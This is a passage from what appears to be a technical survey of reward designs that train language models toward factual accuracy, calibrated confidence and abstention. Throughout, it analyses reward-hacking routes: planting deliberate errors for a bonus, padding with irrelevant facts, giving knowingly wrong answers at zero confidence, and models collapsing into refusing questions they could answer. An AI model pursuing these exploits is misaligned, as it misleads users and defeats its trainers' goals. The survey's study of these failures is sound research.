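| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
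| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The grader's two general items required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, presumably because they were two items in a long list. When FORK applied the same standards to every sentence, most of the padding disappeared. Rewarding a judge's overall preference achieved nearly as high a win rate but lost much more coverage.

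Here too, higher precision comes with lower coverage. With equal weights, FORK covers about three points less of the rubric than the coverage reward does. A version with more weight on coverage closed that gap on the medical questions, but covered 58.9% of the rubric on an outside set of research questions, compared with 64.4% under the coverage reward.

Ryu and colleagues also checked whether the sentences their method marks as unnecessary really are. When they deleted these sentences from 40 answers, coverage hardly fell until they had removed about 40% of the text. The method's judgment of correctness is less reliable, because they describe only a grading model's rating and no search for evidence. A false claim that the grader rates as correct would still be rewarded.

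### Verified facts as targets

In a customer-support system, the checker can compare claims with records. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about a bank's referral program. They had past replies by human operators, which show what customers need to hear. But operators can see records that the model can't, so a model that copies them learns to state things it can't check.

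The researchers therefore had another model break operators' replies into single claims and check each against the documents and customer records available to the agent. It fully verified 74.8% of 8,680 claims. In training, only verified claims serve as coverage targets. The core of the reward is

*p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*)

where *p* is the precision of the answer, judged against the evidence the agent itself looked up, and *c* is the share of the targets that the answer covers. If *c* is zero, even a perfectly supported answer earns 0.3. When an answer makes no factual claims, *p* can't exceed 0.6, so an evasive reply that covers none of the targets earns at most 0.18 from the core. The full reward adds a little for consulting the right documents, lowers *c* if the answer misses what the customer wanted, and multiplies the result by penalties for breaking service rules and for excessive length.

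The table shows the results on 500 past conversations. A judge flagged an answer if it contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. An agent could ask a question or hand the customer to a human instead of answering, so the last column shows how often it answered.

| Training | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Conversations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
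| Supervised, on a stronger model's conversations | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding precision alone reduced false statements but produced evasive answers that often missed the customer's need. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, even with verified targets. Adding the operators' unverified claims to the targets raised the flagged share under the harmonic mean from 32.5% to 39.1%.

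Of the versions in the table, the model trained with the final reward had the fewest flagged answers and answered the most conversations, as a support bonus is supposed to ensure. With the other parts held fixed, replacing the harmonic mean with the formula above lowered the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%. Adding penalties based on reviewers' complaints about earlier answers lowered it to 8.1% and raised the share of needs addressed by ten points. The final model still addressed the customer's need less often than the supervised model.

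Stoianov and colleagues then deployed the agent. In a randomized test with about 17,500 conversations on each side, the share closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% with the company's old scripted bot to 80.8% with the agent. That gain came from the whole system, including new documents and tools. An earlier trial shows the reward's contribution more clearly, because it included the supervised agent with the same tools. The supervised agent closed 82.2% of conversations and the agent trained on the final reward closed 84.4%, so most of the improvement came from replacing the scripted bot. The reward made a clearer difference to accuracy. Human assessors found unsupported facts in 5.0% of the supervised agent's answers and 0.6% of the reward-trained agent's.

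The same trial is a reason to be cautious about judges' preferences. Another version of the reward gave higher scores to answers that resembled model replies for each type of request. A judge calibrated against human choices preferred these answers in 74% of non-tied comparisons, but the agent trained with this reward closed only 78.6% of conversations.

### What a bonus has to pay for

Suppose someone asks when Renner took her doctorate, when she moved to Toronto and what she wrote. The table compares the rewards on six possible answers, leaving out the relevance term of the Meta reward and the extra terms of the customer-support reward. In these scores, precision is a simple share of claims, each claim has its own sentence, and a wrong year doesn't count as coverage.

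| Answer | Meta reward, λ = 0.1 | Customer-support reward | FORK, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three facts, all right | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus three true facts about corrosion | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Only the three facts about corrosion | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The three facts, one wrong | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus the three about corrosion | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
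| "Later years opened new horizons for her" | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

All three rewards rank the empty sentence last or tied for last, so each encourages the model to say something checkable. Under the Meta reward, though, facts about corrosion count as much as facts about Renner. Even if the judge preferred the plain answer and gave it another 0.1, the padded answer would still score higher, 1.05 to 0.99. Under the customer-support reward, filler adds nothing to an answer that is already right, but it can dilute a mistake, raising the score from 0.51 to 0.64. Only under FORK does filler lower the score in both cases. A list of required facts can also partly replace a hedging penalty, because "in the twentieth century" doesn't satisfy an item that requires the year.

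The drawback is that someone has to write the list, and a true, useful fact left off it earns no credit. Under FORK, such a fact even lowers the score. This is manageable for a referral program, but for open-ended questions, the level of detail in an answer depends on the quality of its rubric.

A support bonus therefore has to depend on evidence and on the question, but if the designer also rewards caught errors, its size matters as well. Suppose a fixed payment *b* for each flagged error is added to the Meta reward, and a flagged claim still counts as unsupported. Making a right claim instead of a planted error is then worth more only if *b* is below

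1/(*T* + 2) + λ log((*F* + 2)/(*F* + 1))

With nine claims out of ten supported and λ at 0.1, the limit is 0.093. With 90 out of 100 it is 0.011, so a bonus that looks harmless in a short biography can make planted errors the better choice in a long one. If the model can add planted errors after stating everything it knows, the limit falls to *F*/((*T* + 1)(*T* + 2)), which is 0.068 for the short answer and 0.009 for the long one. Each planted error raises the score when *b* is above that limit.

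A designer could make *b* shrink as the answer grows, or cancel it with the charge and refund from potential-based shaping. The support bonus would then only have to outweigh the risk of an honest mistake.

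## Scoring stated confidence and admitted ignorance

A support bonus gives a model a reason to make claims but no way to express doubt about them. If the model is 70% sure that Renner moved to Toronto in 1962, it can state the year as a fact, give a vaguer date or leave the date out. Other rewards let the model say that it doesn't know, or have it state the year along with how sure it is. None of the rewards in this section gives credit for catching an error. Most score single answers to short questions, where a program can easily check the answer.

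### A neutral score for "I don't know"

If a reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, a guess never scores lower than an abstention. A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only if *p* is above 50%. If an abstention gets *r* instead of 0, the cutoff becomes (1 + *r*)/2.

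The third value also matters in GRPO. Suppose the model gives two responses to the same prompt, and one abstains while the other is wrong. A two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from them. A three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets. The last column is an estimate of how many of the withdrawn answers would have been right, calculated from net totals, as in the earlier calculation for dropped claims.

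| Model and setting | Right, two-way → three-way | Wrong, two-way → three-way | Right among withdrawn answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 52% → 44% | 48% → 19% | 21% |
| Llama, from memory | 37% → 31% | 63% → 21% | 12% |
| Qwen, with documents | 48% → 38% | 50% → 15% | 22% |
| Qwen, from memory | 29% → 19% | 71% → 13% | 15% |

The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. The answers the models withdrew were much less likely to be right than the rest, so they were mostly guesses. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model that was given documents declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

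Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again using Llama with documents on CRAG. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but right answers by another 6.1 points, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

### When abstaining pays too well

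Smaller models can react much more sharply. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and gave a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Payment for abstaining | Cutoff for answering | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
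|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of 0.3 for admitting ignorance, Granite stopped answering all questions, while Qwen gave three-quarters fewer wrong answers and still got 48% of the questions right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these differences are far larger.

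Granite was also poor at selecting which answers to withhold. As the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0, about 43% of the answers it withdrew would have been right, only slightly below its overall accuracy of 49%. For Qwen, as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, about 30% of the withdrawn answers would have been right, compared with 61% overall.

The difference probably comes from how much an average answer earned. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right without the fifth option, so its average answer earned about −0.06, less than an abstention at 0. Qwen got 67.5% right and earned 0.35, more than even an abstention at 0.3. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, which documented a model refusing questions it could still answer, proves that this kind of collapse can happen only if answering everything scores worse than abstaining and the model's decisions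 on different questions depend partly on a shared setting. Because of that shared setting, training that discourages a bad guess also makes good answers less likely.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers to λ moves the confidence cutoff for answering to λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% sure. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this. When the model answers so rarely that a group of eight responses contains at most one answer, a lone answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the cutoff 50%.

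Jha and colleagues found the opposite problem in open-ended mathematics. Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the trained model never abstained. They then tried supervised training before GRPO, teaching the model to abstain on questions it had got wrong. After that, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, it abstained 96% of the time and answered only 2% of questions correctly. The right reward therefore depends on the model, the questions and the earlier training, which makes it hard to set in advance.

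Telling the model the cutoff doesn't solve this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues put a random cutoff in each prompt and set the penalty to match. Their Qwen3-4B model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the cutoff, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

### A reward for honest confidence

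A model that states its confidence doesn't need to know the cutoff. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, has the model give an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. If the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, an answer given with 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it is right and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 if it is wrong.

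Now suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. Its average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its true chance of being right.

Because *p*² is never negative, an honest guess never scores worse than a non-answer that scores 0. *p*² also rises with *p*, so a more likely answer always scores higher. If the model is 70% sure of 1962 and 20% sure of 1958, and states its confidence honestly, 1962 scores 0.49 and 1958 scores 0.04. The model also gains nothing by planting an error, because an answer it knows to be false scores at most 0.

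This protection depends on the stated confidence being roughly accurate. The average reward can also be written as *c*(2*p* − *c*), which is negative when the stated confidence *c* is more than twice the true chance *p* of being correct. A model that states 90% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being correct averages −0.27, so until it learns to lower its confidence, it would do better not to answer.

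The Brier reward is closely related to the rewards for abstaining. Consider a program that shows an answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches a cutoff *t*. The program scores 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for one it withholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the average of this score over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues derived the same reward in much the same way. Training on this reward prepares the model for every cutoff, so the developer can choose one afterward.

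To remedy refusal, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* recommends that the model answer every question and report its confidence, and that a program withhold weak answers only when people use the model. Because the model answers every question during training, it keeps getting feedback on which answers are right. In the paper's tests, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

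Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, once on a modified version of HotpotQA and once on mathematics. HotpotQA questions require two facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of these paragraphs to make some questions uncertain. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

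| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the kind of question it was trained on, the model became much better calibrated and lost less than a point of accuracy. The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward. The researchers also took the HotpotQA model rewarded only for correct answers and prompted it to reason about its uncertainty, but its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

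Calibration remained poor on unfamiliar questions. When Damani and colleagues sampled the model repeatedly, it could give high confidence to several contradictory answers. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several lightly tuned attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a reward of this type. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a limitation that may explain this. As with admissions of failure, GRPO can reinforce only the confidence values that the model already samples.

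### When a wrong answer pays better

Whether a likelier answer always earns more depends on the weight of the calibration term. If a designer doubles that weight, the reward becomes *y* − 2(*c* − *y*)². Stating the true chance, *p*, is still best, but it now earns 2*p*² − *p* on average.

| Chance of being right, stated honestly | Average reward, weight 1 | Average reward, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
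| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With the doubled weight, a model that is 30% sure scores higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Its stated confidence is then perfectly accurate, but the reader loses a 30% chance of a right answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

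They also worked out which rewards encourage honest confidence without giving the model a reason to answer wrongly. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. For the model to earn the most by stating its confidence honestly, *f* must rise at a rate of (1 − *c*)*w* and *g* must fall at a rate of *cw*, where *w* is never negative and may depend on *c*. To remove any incentive to answer wrongly, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero.

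Both schemes in the table meet the first requirement. The scheme with weight 1 also meets the second, because an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. The scheme with weight 2 fails the second, because the same answer earns −1 if right and 0 if wrong. The requirement on near-zero confidence is enough because, when confidence is honest, the expected score changes with the chance of being right at a rate of *f* − *g*, and this difference is smallest when confidence is lowest.

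Tan and colleagues tested these and other schemes on small models, using variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, grouped by question difficulty.

| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
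| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |

With a weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, it stopped getting any answers right. By the end of a run, a model might respond "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The researchers count this as a wrong answer, so some of what they call hacking is the model declining to answer. Rewarding calibration alone drove accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset.

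BigMath fits this pattern less well, because the model kept trying to answer the hard questions even though it got only a third of them right, well below the 50% cutoff. Perhaps it could answer so many other questions reliably that answering was worthwhile overall, as seems to have happened with Qwen on the medical questions. Tan and colleagues don't determine when hacking begins.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One scheme that meets it, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%. The condition removes the incentive to be wrong, but a reward that meets it can still be hard to learn from.

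### A confidence for every claim

A model writing a biography has to give a confidence for each claim, and it also chooses which claims to make. If a program scores each claim with the RLCR reward and adds up the results, a claim with an honest confidence contributes *p*². Every claim with any chance of being right then raises the total, including true claims about corrosion in general, so this method encourages padding, much as a reward for detail does. If the program averages the scores instead, the model does best by making only its surest claim and omitting the rest, much as it would under a reward for precision.

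The score also favors coarse claims. With the chances used earlier for Renner's move, the exact day earns 0.09, the year 0.49 and the century about 1. The century would be a wrong answer to a question that asks for the year, but a biography doesn't require that precision. A designer could multiply each claim's score by the amount of information in the claim, which would give the day 0.09, the year 0.26 and the century 0.18. The model would still score best by stating the true chance, because the multiplier doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

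In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. Their GRPO reward is a logarithmic score, averaged over sentences, with a small bonus for correctness. When the Llama model rated sentences in fixed texts, its calibration error fell from 15.2% after supervised training to 2.5% after GRPO. When it wrote and rated its own text, the error fell from 15.1% to 8.2%.

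This reward does not meet the condition that Tan and colleagues later proposed. Under the formula in its published code, a true sentence given full confidence earns 33.1, and a false one given zero confidence earns 31.6. A sentence with an even chance of being true earns about 27.7, even if the model rates its confidence honestly. A model could therefore increase its reward by replacing doubtful sentences with plainly false ones and giving those zero confidence.

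Between supervised training and the end of GRPO, the model's average answer went from 132 words to 131, and its factuality score stayed at 0.73. Zhang and colleagues take this, along with similar figures for variety of content and vocabulary, as a sign that the model wasn't hacking the reward. But they didn't count checkable claims or measure how specific those claims were, so the answers may still have become vaguer.

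Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, attached confidences to single claims. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, reasons about a question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence, and VeriScore checks them. They first tried to train accuracy and calibration together with GRPO, giving each claim

*y* + 1 − (*c* − *y*)² − ε

where ε is a fixed cost per claim. Accuracy on FactBench, a set of everyday factual requests, rose from 78.1% to 83.9%, but about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. As more claims became right, high confidence was nearly always the safe choice. Liu and Wang also blame GRPO's single score per response. Two responses make different claims, so the difference in their rewards mostly reflects which claims were true and says little about which confidences were apt.

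The added 1 also means that a model could increase its joint reward by adding false claims and stating zero confidence in them. In the main experiments, the penalty ε was 0.6, so a claim the model knows to be false receives 0.4 if the model states zero confidence. The observed overconfidence shows that the model did not do this.

They then trained for the two goals separately. After training the model to make relevant, checkable claims, they used direct preference optimization on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences, favoring the response whose confidences better matched the accuracy of its claims. Finally, they trained for accuracy using GRPO, with a reward of 1 − ε for a right claim and −ε for a wrong one. They excluded the confidence values from this update so that it wouldn't distort them.

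Accuracy reached 84.4% on FactBench and 65.9% on biographies. The Meta reward gave 47.1% on biographies, but the comparison is a little uneven because VeriScore extracted the claims from the Meta model's text, while the new model listed its own. The confidences improved less. On FactBench, a right claim had a higher confidence than a wrong one in about 67% of comparisons (chance would give 50%), up from 60% before the calibration stage.

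The penalty ε works like the support bonus in reverse. At 0.6, a claim is worth making if it is more than 60% likely to be right. At 1.0, a right claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses 1, so a model should stop making claims. Liu and Wang found that the model became conservative at 1.0 and covered fewer of the facts on a reference list. At 0.6, its coverage stayed close to the original model's. They could then trade coverage for accuracy without retraining by hiding claims below a chosen confidence.

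Checking every claim takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues avoided this in mathematics by training a model's confidence in each step of a solution using only whether the final answer was right. A program highlights doubtful steps instead of deleting them, because later steps depend on earlier ones. On a hard competition test, hiding doubtful steps improved the ratio of right to wrong material by 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The approach needs a final answer to check, which a biography doesn't have.

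Another option is to leave the writing model's reward unchanged. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a second model splits a finished answer into claims, a verifier scores each one, and a statistical correction turns the scores into probabilities that the claims are correct. Claims marked 0.85 should be wrong about 15% of the time. Because no reward depends on the scores, they give the writing model no incentive to make a date vague or insert an error deliberately. They also don't train it to be more accurate.
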